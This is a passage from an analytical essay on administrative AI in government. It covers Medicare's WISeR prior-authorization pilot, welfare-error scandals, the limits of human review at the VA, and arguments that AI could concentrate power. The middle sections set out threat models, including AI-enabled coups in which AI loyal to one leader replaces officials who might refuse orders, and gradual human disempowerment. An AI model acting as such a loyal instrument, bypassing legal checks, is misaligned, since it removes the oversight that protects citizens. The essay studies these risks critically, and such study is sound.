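Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year pilot in six states. For certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, doctors there must now either request approval in advance or have their bill reviewed before Medicare pays it. Private companies do the reviews, and Medicare encourages them to use AI.

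*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes how this affected Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma. Every quarter for several years, he has driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for a spinal injection. In February he arrived and learned that he needed approval first. He went back about a month later, so getting one injection took ten hours of driving.

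Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews. It pays the WISeR companies a share of "averted expenses", according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, the congressional watchdog. The share can be as much as 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has sued the government for records about the pilot. If a treatment would cost Medicare $2,000, a company on that rate would earn about $400 for refusing the request, provided the refusal stood, and nothing for approving it. This hypothetical example leaves out a further discount that Medicare applies.

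The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, replies that the program's details discourage wrongful refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost. The company gets at most one payment per patient for each treatment, and loses it if the refusal is later overturned. CMS also audits decisions and can expel a company that performs badly.

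CMS also defends the pilot's purpose. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the pilot covers a narrow list of treatments with a history of fraud or overuse and excludes emergencies. Some of these treatments can injure patients who never needed them. In the Federal Register's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS cites evidence that an earlier approval scheme for routine ambulance trips did not harm access to care or its quality.

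Those safeguards are real, but they work best for a patient whose doctor persists. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that nobody can appeal against a refusal until the doctor has performed the treatment and submitted a claim. Many doctors will not perform it if they expect to go unpaid. If the doctor gives up, nobody appeals, and the company keeps its fee whether or not the refusal was right. Records that EFF obtained show that a low quality score cuts the company's payments by only 5–10%, which would leave at least $360 of the hypothetical $400.

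The same records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Decisions were supposed to take 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. In a background note critical of the pilot, the Senate Finance Committee (2026) reports that companies often met the deadline by refusing the request, which forced the doctor to submit it again.

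Patients in the pilot states got less treatment. Researchers compared health records there with records from the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections were 15% below the expected level and the other targeted treatments were nearly 20% below it, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months. The researchers could not tell whether patients had lost care they needed. If most of the injections patients did not get would have done no good, the pilot is working as intended.

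It is also unclear how much of the trouble has to do with AI. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS warned four of the six companies about their performance between January and March. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and another had sent no letters. These are ordinary failures of a rushed launch, and the companies that replied explained them that way. Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. CMS did question Virtix about a pattern of refusals, but the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

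Paying reviewers for refusals has caused problems without AI. DLA Piper recalls that when CMS paid auditors a share of what they recovered, this led to a surge in refusals and a large backlog of appeals. So far WISeR is better evidence about incentives than about AI. The AI matters because it lets a company review many more requests under the same incentive, and CMS has said it may extend WISeR to more treatments and regions.

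The pilot is at least easy to stop. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July 2026 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but Congress could still cut off its funding in the next spending bill. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) calls for stronger legal limits on automated decisions across government, so that patients would not have to depend on a vote in Congress.

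### Food assistance

American states are buying similar tools for food assistance, which goes to roughly 36 million people. The federal government used to pay the full cost of the benefits, but under a law that President Trump signed in 2025, most states that get at least 6% of payments wrong will eventually have to pay between 5% and 15% of it. At the 15% rate, a state that distributed $2 billion a year would owe $300 million, far more than the roughly $1 million that Blake reports Nevada paid for its software.

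Michigan, which used MiDAS, now has a tool called MiCARA that checks claims for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves them. It reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per case. Nevada's system ranks existing cases by risk, and its supplier, SAS, says it helps caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments. West Virginia has bought the same product, and Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning.

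Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all tell critics that the software assists caseworkers and does not decide anything. Nevada officials add that nobody has wrongly lost benefits or had them delayed because of the state's system. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case by mistake, so outsiders cannot do the calculation about false flags for the state where it is most needed.

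These tools are much less harsh than MiDAS. A flag leads to a review rather than a fine, and some reviews will find families who are getting too little. The worry is that the main error rate, which states have to reduce, counts overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful refusals of eligible families, which the government measures separately. A caseworker with a complicated file can therefore protect the state's figures by asking for one more document and refusing the claim when it doesn't arrive. Software that is good at finding complicated files can lead to wrongful refusals in this way even if it makes no errors.

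### The reply that people also err on a large scale

Defenders of automation can fairly point out that the processes these systems replace also make errors. Payment errors in the food assistance that American states administer equalled 10.62% of the money paid out in the 2025 financial year, mostly because of honest mistakes by claimants and staff. The programme costs somewhat under $100 billion a year, so the errors came to about $10 billion, which is far more than the total of all the Robodebt notices, though few people call it a scandal.

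The comparison is not quite fair, since most of that $10 billion is overpayments, which hurt the treasury more than the claimants. But human officials also unjustly refuse claims and punish people. Dutch officials decided without a model to stop payments to whole groups of parents, and the Dutch student grants office once gave women less than men.

Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a person or a computer system is responsible for an error. Shorey cites a case from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which Indiana replaced interviews by experienced caseworkers with online forms and a call centre. New staff took calls that were too complicated for them and could not keep up with millions of pages, and refusals rose by 50%. People made those mistakes, but only because the state had reorganised the work around a computer system.

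The defenders' better reply is that a machine's mistakes are easier to undo. The Australian government could cancel every averaged debt with one decision, because its computers recorded which debts relied on averaging. If 500 clerks had each made their own mistakes, somebody would have had to reopen every file. Mistakes should also be easier to discover when a machine makes the same one repeatedly, since an auditor will keep seeing it in a check of a few hundred cases. In Michigan, 93% of the fraud findings reviewed were wrong, so a sample of 20 would probably have revealed the problem.

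Nobody took that sample in time, or those who knew did not act on it. An unfair clerk can also harm only as many people as one clerk can handle, and a claimant may get a kinder one next time. The number of people a scheme wrongs is roughly:

wrong decisions per week × weeks until somebody stops it

Automation has raised the first number enormously. The agency that once investigated 20,000 Australians a year could later write to that many in a week. The second number depends on courts, elections and embarrassed ministers, who have not become much faster. Automation will do less harm than people only if agencies use the uniformity of its mistakes to find them early. (The section *Whether human review and legal rules catch the errors* looks at why reviewers so often fail to, including on veterans' claims.)

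### What governments could repay and what they could not

Premise 1, that each task is narrow and low in stakes, is true of tasks whose results somebody checks before acting on them, but not of tasks whose results take effect unless the citizen objects. Dividing someone's annual income by 26 is a very narrow task, but it led to debts of thousands of dollars for people who had recently been out of work, because the government had attached legal consequences to the result.

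Premise 4, that people can appeal and the government can repay them, has more support than critics sometimes admit. Australia returned the money and cancelled the debts. Michigan made refunds within about four years of the system's launch. Dutch parents can receive more than they lost in benefits. If lost money were the only harm, these repayment schemes would count as slow but successful.

Much of the harm could not be undone. A refund in 2020 does not give a family back the flat it lost in 2017, and an eventual approval does not undo the three months someone spent in pain waiting for an injection. Appeals corrected individual cases without changing the rule, as the Australian tribunal's rulings showed, so people who did not appeal got nothing until the scheme collapsed.

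Some parents in the Dutch scandal also lost their children, temporarily or permanently. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,600 children of affected parents who were placed outside the home between 2015 and 2021. It is hard to know how many would otherwise have stayed with their parents. When the agency later compared victims with similar families, it did not find that the scandal had raised the rate of placements. The debt may still have been decisive in some families, since the comparison measured an average effect, and compensation cannot give those children back the time they lost with their parents.

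In Australia, two mothers wrote to a Senate inquiry about sons who had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt notices. The government also disclosed that 663 people it had recorded as vulnerable died after it sent them a letter. That figure does not show that the letters caused the deaths, because among several hundred thousand people, many of them ill or poor, hundreds would have died over those years anyway. The number of deaths caused by Robodebt is unknown, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

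None of these cases comes close to a catastrophe on any of the definitions in the first section. The known deaths are far too few, and the scandals did not end in a lasting loss of control over government. Judges ruled against the schemes, members of parliament investigated them, one cabinet resigned, and the governments paid, though this took between two years and more than ten.

Critics can accept that and still maintain that wrongful decisions are the *main* danger, since they have already happened repeatedly in rich democracies with independent courts, while administrative AI has not caused a catastrophe anywhere. This is a good reason for an agency to put most of its everyday safety work into preventing such decisions, but it is less conclusive as a ranking of dangers. A one-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills ten million people amounts, on average, to 1,000 deaths, which is probably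 more than all three scandals caused. We cannot judge from Robodebt whether the chance is anywhere near that high, because its software could only send letters and collect debts, and the courts were still free to stop it, as they eventually did.

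## The case that it could concentrate power

Some researchers worry less about wrongful decisions than about software that reliably obeys a leader whom no court can stop. Leaders rely on thousands of officials to carry out their orders, and some of those officials delay, object or refuse. If AI did their work, a leader who wanted to break the law would need help from fewer people. A government might also have less reason to look after citizens whose work it no longer needed.

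### Why a ruler needs officials

The fullest version of the first worry comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Much of their report, which Forethought published, is about weapons, hacking and the heads of AI companies, but one strand concerns ordinary government staff. It has five steps:

1. Nobody rules alone. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers.
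2. Those people can refuse an order, use their discretion in carrying it out, or expose it.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their jobs.
4. A leader could make that AI loyal to one person, which is very hard to do with thousands of human beings.
5. The leader could then give orders that human staff would have blocked.

The fourth step needs the most support, and Davidson and colleagues do not think AI would be slavishly loyal by default. They expect strong pressure for government systems to obey the law, but they see three ways that pressure could fail. First, leaders want obedient systems for everyday reasons, long before any of them considers seizing power, and they have the authority to insist. Second, it is hard to write down how a system should behave when laws, instructions and ethics conflict. Third, a government may deploy AI hastily and with little scrutiny in a war or a pandemic.

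In one scenario, a popular president announces AI systems for the whole executive branch. The systems must put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it.

For administrative offices, the nearer danger is what political scientists call backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power from inside the system, as happened recently in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. They also point out that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use. A tax office that can audit 2,000 firms a year might, with cheap AI, audit all 100,000 in the country. It could then penalize only the opposition's donors for the violations it found,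 and every penalty could be lawful.

### How capable the AI would have to be

Davidson and colleagues consider AI far more capable than a good office assistant. It would surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, including strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and public administration. In April 2025 they judged existing systems too limited to help much with a coup, but they thought AI this advanced could plausibly arrive within five to ten years.

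The administrative systems now in use mostly sort comments, rank claims and draft text for officials, which is a long way from concentrating power. But AI models have improved faster than agencies have adopted them. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that by November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some of their companies' unreleased models would ever be safe to release. The systems agencies have deployed are therefore a poor guide to what they could deploy in 2029.

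The high bar also applies to the coup as a whole rather than to each part of it. To replace a clerk who might refuse an order, a system only has to do the clerk's job, and simple software has done some clerks' jobs for decades. When a Dutch speed camera records a driver speeding, for example, a computer issues the fine, so no police officer can give a warning instead. Similarly, a government could stop its opponents' housing benefit with a list of names and a few lines of code.

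The third step is therefore already true for much routine processing. It is not yet true for the officials whose refusal would matter most: government lawyers who have to defend orders in court, auditors who check where money went, and election officials who certify results.

### Do officials refuse?

Davidson and colleagues' main example of a refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973. President Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening.

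The refusals did not stop Nixon, because he needed only one person to agree and the third he asked did. But they turned a personnel decision into a national scandal. Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August.

There is also plenty of evidence that officials comply. Australian staff kept Robodebt going for two years after a tribunal member had ruled against its method. Dutch officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents. Some staff presumably objected, but no refusal ended either scheme. Each person handled a small part of a scheme that ministers had approved and that looked lawful to someone doing that part. Richardson, by contrast, received one order with an obvious purpose from a president under investigation.

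Officials therefore seem to be a weak check on bad policy and a better one on flagrant abuse. They often act by delaying decisions or making them public. For example, six employees told ProPublica about the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Gemini. Replacing such employees with software would leave fewer people who could tell reporters about such plans.

Numbers help as well. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or exposing it:

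chance that at least one does = 1 − 0.9^20 = about 88%

If copies of one AI model do all 20 jobs and all respond to the order in the same way, the chance is 10%. The 88% figure is too high for most offices, because real officials influence one another and a leader can pick those likely to comply. Even so, a varied staff gives an illegal order more chances to fail than copies of one model do.

The same independence that lets officials stall an illegal order also lets them stall a lawful programme that voters chose. People who want a more obedient civil service are therefore not necessarily planning to abuse it.

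### DOGE's plans for staff and data

DOGE is the closest thing to a real test, because it tried to shrink the American civil service, automate its work and pool its data at the same time. As the effort began in February 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders reported in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that the administration was encouraging tens of thousands of staff to resign, while DOGE ran sensitive government data through AI programs to look for spending to cut. An official following DOGE told The Washington Post that its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines".

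Schneier and Sanders compare civil servants to ballast, the weight that keeps a ship steady. A new president can sign any number of orders, but little changes until many people change what they do. If AI did the work, a president could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group by editing a single instruction. Schneier and Sanders accept that this need not be disastrous, since it could help a new government carry out its voters' wishes quickly, but they worry that it would help an authoritarian just as much.

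*Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025) argues that the AI would not even have to work. It would only have to look like a plausible substitute for an agency's staff until they were removed. Whoever wrote the system's instructions would then determine the agency's purpose, and if the system broke down, the government would depend on the companies that built it.

The administration described its purpose as efficiency. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran the technology arm of the General Services Administration, told his staff that many programmes would still have to exist under a smaller government, which he called a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". He also wanted a central data repository for analysing government contracts. President Trump's March 2025 order on sharing data between agencies was titled *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information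 Silos*.

That aim is reasonable, since an agency that can see another's records may notice that it is paying somebody who has died or has already claimed elsewhere. But pooling the data also helps an official find everything the state knows about a critic.

By September 2025, neither the hopes nor the fears about an AI workforce had come true. In *AI in Government* (2025), Schneier and Sanders found few savings or successful automations. They blamed the aims of the people in charge rather than the technology, and noted that the administration had dismissed independent inspectors general, who investigate their own agencies.

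A leader can weaken officials as a check on power by getting rid of them, even without AI. Leaders have usually held back because an emptied agency stops working. Benefits go unpaid, permits pile up and voters notice. Good administrative AI would prevent much of that disruption, and this is the main way it adds to the danger of concentrated power. DOGE cut staff before the software was ready, so it did not show what happens when a leader can empty an agency without disrupting its work.

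The courts have dealt with the data more than with the staffing. On 20 October 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, broke the law by disclosing millions of employees' records to DOGE agents, according to the EFF post *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026). The Fortune article *Judge* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that government lawyers "barely defend" the access.

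Even so, the ruling came 21 months after the administration took office, and it may not undo much. The judge, Denise Cote, has yet to decide on a remedy, and the government argues that none is necessary, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want DOGE's agents to delete any copies of the data they still hold.

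In a separate case, a judge in Maryland is allowing lawyers to gather evidence on whether DOGE disobeyed her orders to stop using Social Security data. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that the administration failed to persuade her to drop the inquiry. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, the court failed to restrain DOGE because its orders depend on officials obeying them.

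### A state that needs its citizens less

In the second argument nobody has to plan anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions through a long series of sensible decisions to use AI. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically.
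2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because nothing runs without human work.
3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI will make it easier to pursue them.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to others, as when companies use their profits to shape the law.
6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

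The second step is the most important part of the argument. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and staff, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains much of what governments do for them. States paid for schools partly to get skilled workers, and extended political rights partly to get willing soldiers. Countries that live on oil revenue, known as rentier states, need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them.

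An invented example shows the incentive. A government collects $100 billion a year from taxes on wages and $10 billion from taxes on AI companies. It is considering a crackdown on protest that would reduce wages, and the tax on them, by 10%:

loss today = $10 billion out of $110 billion, or about 9% of revenue

loss if AI supplies $90 billion and wages $20 billion = $2 billion out of $110 billion, or about 2%

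The crackdown is equally cruel in both cases, but in the second the treasury hardly notices.

Kulveit and colleagues list the reasons a ruler might prefer administrative AI to human officials. AI systems that a government successfully controls do not build up power of their own, take bribes or object on principle. The first two are real advantages, and for a while the result might look like excellent government, with less crime, more revenue and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing ones mean, and citizens would find it harder to understand decisions well enough to oppose them.

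The argument is less convincing over the next few years. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that workers' pay has made up about 60% of the American economy for more than a century. Replacing some clerks does not change that, and a government in 2029 will almost certainly still depend on taxing people who work. The part about officials could come true sooner, since a government can automate its offices whether or not the rest of the economy does the same.

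People can also have political power without economic leverage. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that in both examples most adults still work, and humans run the police, the courts and the tax office. They think it is hard to see how much this human involvement matters because nobody has ever lived without it. They may be right, but the lack of any such case also means that we can't cleanly test their argument against history.

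### Too much state or too little

AI could also weaken governments. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally strong. A despotic state, on one side of the corridor, crushes society, while an absent state, on the other, cannot keep order or protect anybody's rights.

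AI could make government more despotic, first by making it cheap to monitor people. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police mostly ignore it. An agency with enough AI could be as strict with people as the regulators were with the software, for example by penalising every tenant whose form arrived a day late.

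AI can also weaken the state when people and companies use it to hide income, invent identities or make their affairs too complicated to follow, and agencies cannot keep up. DOGE could have made the US government both more intrusive, by pooling data, and less able to do its job, through the loss of experienced staff.

Bullock and colleagues assume AI at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They set a lower bar than Davidson and colleagues, but one still far above the systems in the American inventory, where they found no agents that completed varied and complex tasks by themselves. They also expect benefits. AI staff might carry out a legislature's instructions more faithfully than human officials do, and auditors might see an agency's work as it happens. This faithfulness is much the same quality as the loyalty that Davidson and colleagues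 fear. Whether it protects citizens depends on whose instructions the system follows when the legislature and the president disagree.

### The companies' quarrel about handing over decisions

People might also give up control because they think AI will decide better. AI companies argued publicly about this possibility in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, in that once AI prevents disasters better than people can, more people will die if humans insist on keeping control.

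Mills linked this view to remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei talked of turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources. He also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

Leaders of rival companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

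Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that a society should not give up self-determination for efficiency, just as it should not accept an autocrat who decides faster. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

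All these companies want customers and public goodwill, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what they would do. Amodei's distinction is more useful, but it is hardest to apply in government offices. Deciding whether a grandson in the spare room reduces a tenant's housing benefit is a task with a beginning and an end. It is also an exercise of state power over her, and a million such decisions amount to a housing policy. An agency could therefore give AI a large share of governing one task at a time, without any minister deciding that AI should govern.

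### What people feel when AI does the work

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested whether citizens would mind this. Their sample was 1,201 people from a British online panel, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and political affiliation, and they published their hypotheses and methods in advance.

Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare and bail decisions. For each topic, they saw one of five versions, chosen at random. In one, human officials did the work. In another, AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits but each added a drawback: the government could no longer manage without the AI, nobody could effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them. Participants then rated their agreement with statements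 such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

| Version | Feeling of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but the government depends on it | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but nobody can challenge it | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but nobody can see how it decides | 5.43 |

Describing only the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on the same scale, but also made people feel less in control. Adding any of the drawbacks pushed trust below the level for human officials, and 65.6% to 70.5% of people then wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because people approve of an efficient system at first but stop approving as they learn what it involves.

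The large effects call for some caution because no version described the drawbacks of human officials, who can also be impossible to challenge or understand. Some of the rise from 4.14 to 5.43 may be a reaction to bad news about government in general. Participants also answered within minutes of reading about imaginary systems, and how much control people feel they have can differ from how much they actually have. The smaller effect is more informative, because people felt a loss of control even when the text contained only good news.

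Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will fail to notice or resist a gradual loss of influence. These participants noticed at once, but only because somebody had told them that AI was doing the work. Nobody tells a tenant who receives an ordinary-looking letter from the council that AI was involved.

### What would still stand in a leader's way

Automating the clerks would still leave human ministers, agency heads and judges. Nobody is proposing to automate ministers or agency heads, except in Albania, where the prime minister is responsible for a virtual minister. Leaders tend to appoint loyal people to these posts, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus were Nixon's own appointees, so the most famous American refusal came from officials whom AI is least likely to replace. Judges ended Robodebt and ruled against the personnel office, though years or months after the harm began.

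Developers could also build AI that refuses to help anyone seize power. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their systems to follow the law, and they want governments to adopt a rule that official AI must not serve partisan interests. They also want government contracts for AI to limit how it can be used, since a government cannot change those terms on its own. They think many leaders would try to seize power only if it were easy, so even imperfect limits could prevent most attempts. Today's leaders have a selfish reason to accept such limits, because their opponents may run the same systems after the next election.

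If this worked, uniformity would become an advantage. A model that reliably refused to remove opposition voters from the electoral roll would refuse in every office, whereas a leader can usually find some person willing to do it.

But the rule "follow the law" gives little guidance when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. An AI system also relies on the information people give it, so a leader could describe an illegal purge of the electoral roll as routine maintenance. Contracts have limits too, because a government can switch to another supplier, as American agencies using Claude had to do after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A democratic objection is that a company gains something like a veto over an elected government if its model determines which orders are lawful.

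Better records are a more modest protection, but probably a more achievable one. An official can give an improper instruction by telephone and later deny it, whereas an instruction to an AI system can leave a log of who gave it, when, and which files it changed. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers keep such logs and review them for patterns of misuse, because a single request may look innocent. The logs offer protection only if someone outside the leader's control can read them, which is why the dismissal of the inspectors general matters more than DOGE's failed automations.

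The most serious objection to the coup argument is that clerks have never decided who rules. Davidson and colleagues' own historical examples support this. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. A leader who loses an election and wants to stay needs the army and the police to obey, or at least to do nothing. Software that obediently administers benefits would not help much with that. If AI soldiers ever make the armed forces equally obedient, those soldiers will be the main danger and administrative AI a secondary one.

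Some office work does directly affect who holds power, however. Clerks keep the electoral roll, count the votes, pay the judges and the police, and choose whom to audit. A leader who controlled all of that through software that carried out any order could make an election much harder to lose and officials much more afraid to object, without deploying soldiers. This seems unlikely in an established democracy by 2029, but less unlikely where the government already controls the courts and the press. The risk is a good reason to keep human officials in those offices, with secure jobs and the authority to refuse orders, even if software does the work better.

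## Whether human review and legal rules catch the errors

Agencies can nearly always point to an official who reviews what their software produces, so premise 3 is usually at least nominally true. But the review prevents harm only if that official would notice a wrong answer and could change it. The fullest evidence comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays disability compensation to almost six million people and has automated parts of the work. Its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), publishes unusually detailed reports.

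### What a reviewer needs

To correct a machine's errors, a reviewer needs enough time to examine the case, and needs evidence that did not come from the machine. An officer who sees only an LLM's summary of a tenant's file can tell whether the summary is clearly written, but not whether it leaves out a bank statement. The reviewer also needs the authority to reach a different answer and must be able to use that authority without being penalized.

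Time is often the tightest limit. An official who receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has:

480 minutes ÷ 200 = 2.4 minutes for each

That is 25 an hour, without a break. In October 2023 a district director at VA told colleagues that "25 an hour is unrealistic" unless the person simply approves everything. The directors were discussing a senior official in Philadelphia who gave claims their final approval. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) found that this official had approved about 85,300 claims in three years, spending an average of 4.7 minutes on each, compared with about 21 minutes for colleagues elsewhere.

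The watchdog checked 32 of the official's decisions from the first half of 2024, found at least one error in 27 of them, and estimated an error rate of about 84%. Some of the errors had no effect on payments. AI was not the issue, so the case is useful evidence about hurried sign-off in general. But we can't tell how much of the error rate was due to speed, because the watchdog did not check a matching sample from slower colleagues.

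Local managers said the official handled mostly simple claims. They also benefited from the official's output, which made up more than 35% of the office's target for completed claims each year. VA checked about three of the official's cases a month, less than 1% of the total, and the official passed those reviews.

Disagreeing with the system can also put an employee's job at risk. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports that VA staff who miss their production targets face an improvement plan that can end in dismissal, so time spent proving the software wrong counts against them. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes an employee whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. VA approved the employee's blog and later let him go. This does not prove that VA let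 him go because of his criticism, but colleagues with similar doubts may well conclude that it did.

A weakness at one stage reduces the value of the others. Suppose an officer opens the original documents in half of all cases, spots 80% of the errors in those, and overrules the machine on 90% of the errors spotted:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of errors caught

The earlier example of an agency with a million claims assumed that officials catch 60% of the errors. If they catch 36%, the number of wrong decisions left standing after appeals rises from 4,000 to 6,400.

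### When officials follow the machine

The usual worry is automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily. The best-known experiments on it in government found less of it than many people expected. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three studies in the Netherlands in which participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction and other information that gave them reason to doubt it. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two studies had 605 and 904 participants, and the third used the same design with 1,345 civil servants.

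People did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the human expert in any of the three studies. In the second study, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the childcare-benefit scandal had just made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

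These results offer only limited reassurance about human review. The studies compared trust in a machine with trust in a person, so an official who accepted every recommendation from either would show no automation bias by that measure. Participants also judged only a few invented cases and had no backlog.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human reviewers would stop a system that discriminated. The 1,400 participants were professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from an AI system that discriminated, others from one designed to be fair. They followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and said they wanted guidance on when to overrule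 the system. They were not officials, but a benefits officer with a target to meet and no such guidance is in a similar position.

Claims software at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) applies fixed rules and displays a warning when a proposed decision seems to break one. Staff can override the warning if they give a reason. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that they did so 50,800 times in six months of 2024. About 5,200 of those overrides were wrong. In another 4,700, staff were right to override the warning but gave an inadequate reason.

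Officials who overruled the software were right about 90% of the time, which is a strong argument for letting them do it. But the watchdog sampled only overrides, so its review doesn't show how often officials accepted a warning they should have overruled. Automation bias would show up in the cases it did not sample.

An agency can also use overrides to find where its software may be wrong. VA made reviewing overrides a duty of its quality teams in 2018, dropped the procedure in 2019 and removed the duty in 2020. It had never published guidance on what counts as a good reason for an override. A new dashboard for tracking overrides is due by the end of 2026.

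### Can a review requirement do harm?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that rules requiring human review can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most relied on people for a kind of oversight that research suggests they do badly. The requirement makes a faulty system look legitimate because the agency can point to the reviewer. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line official who had little control over the system.

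Green would require an agency, before adopting a system, to show why an algorithm suits the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of review works. The public or its representatives could then approve or reject the plan.

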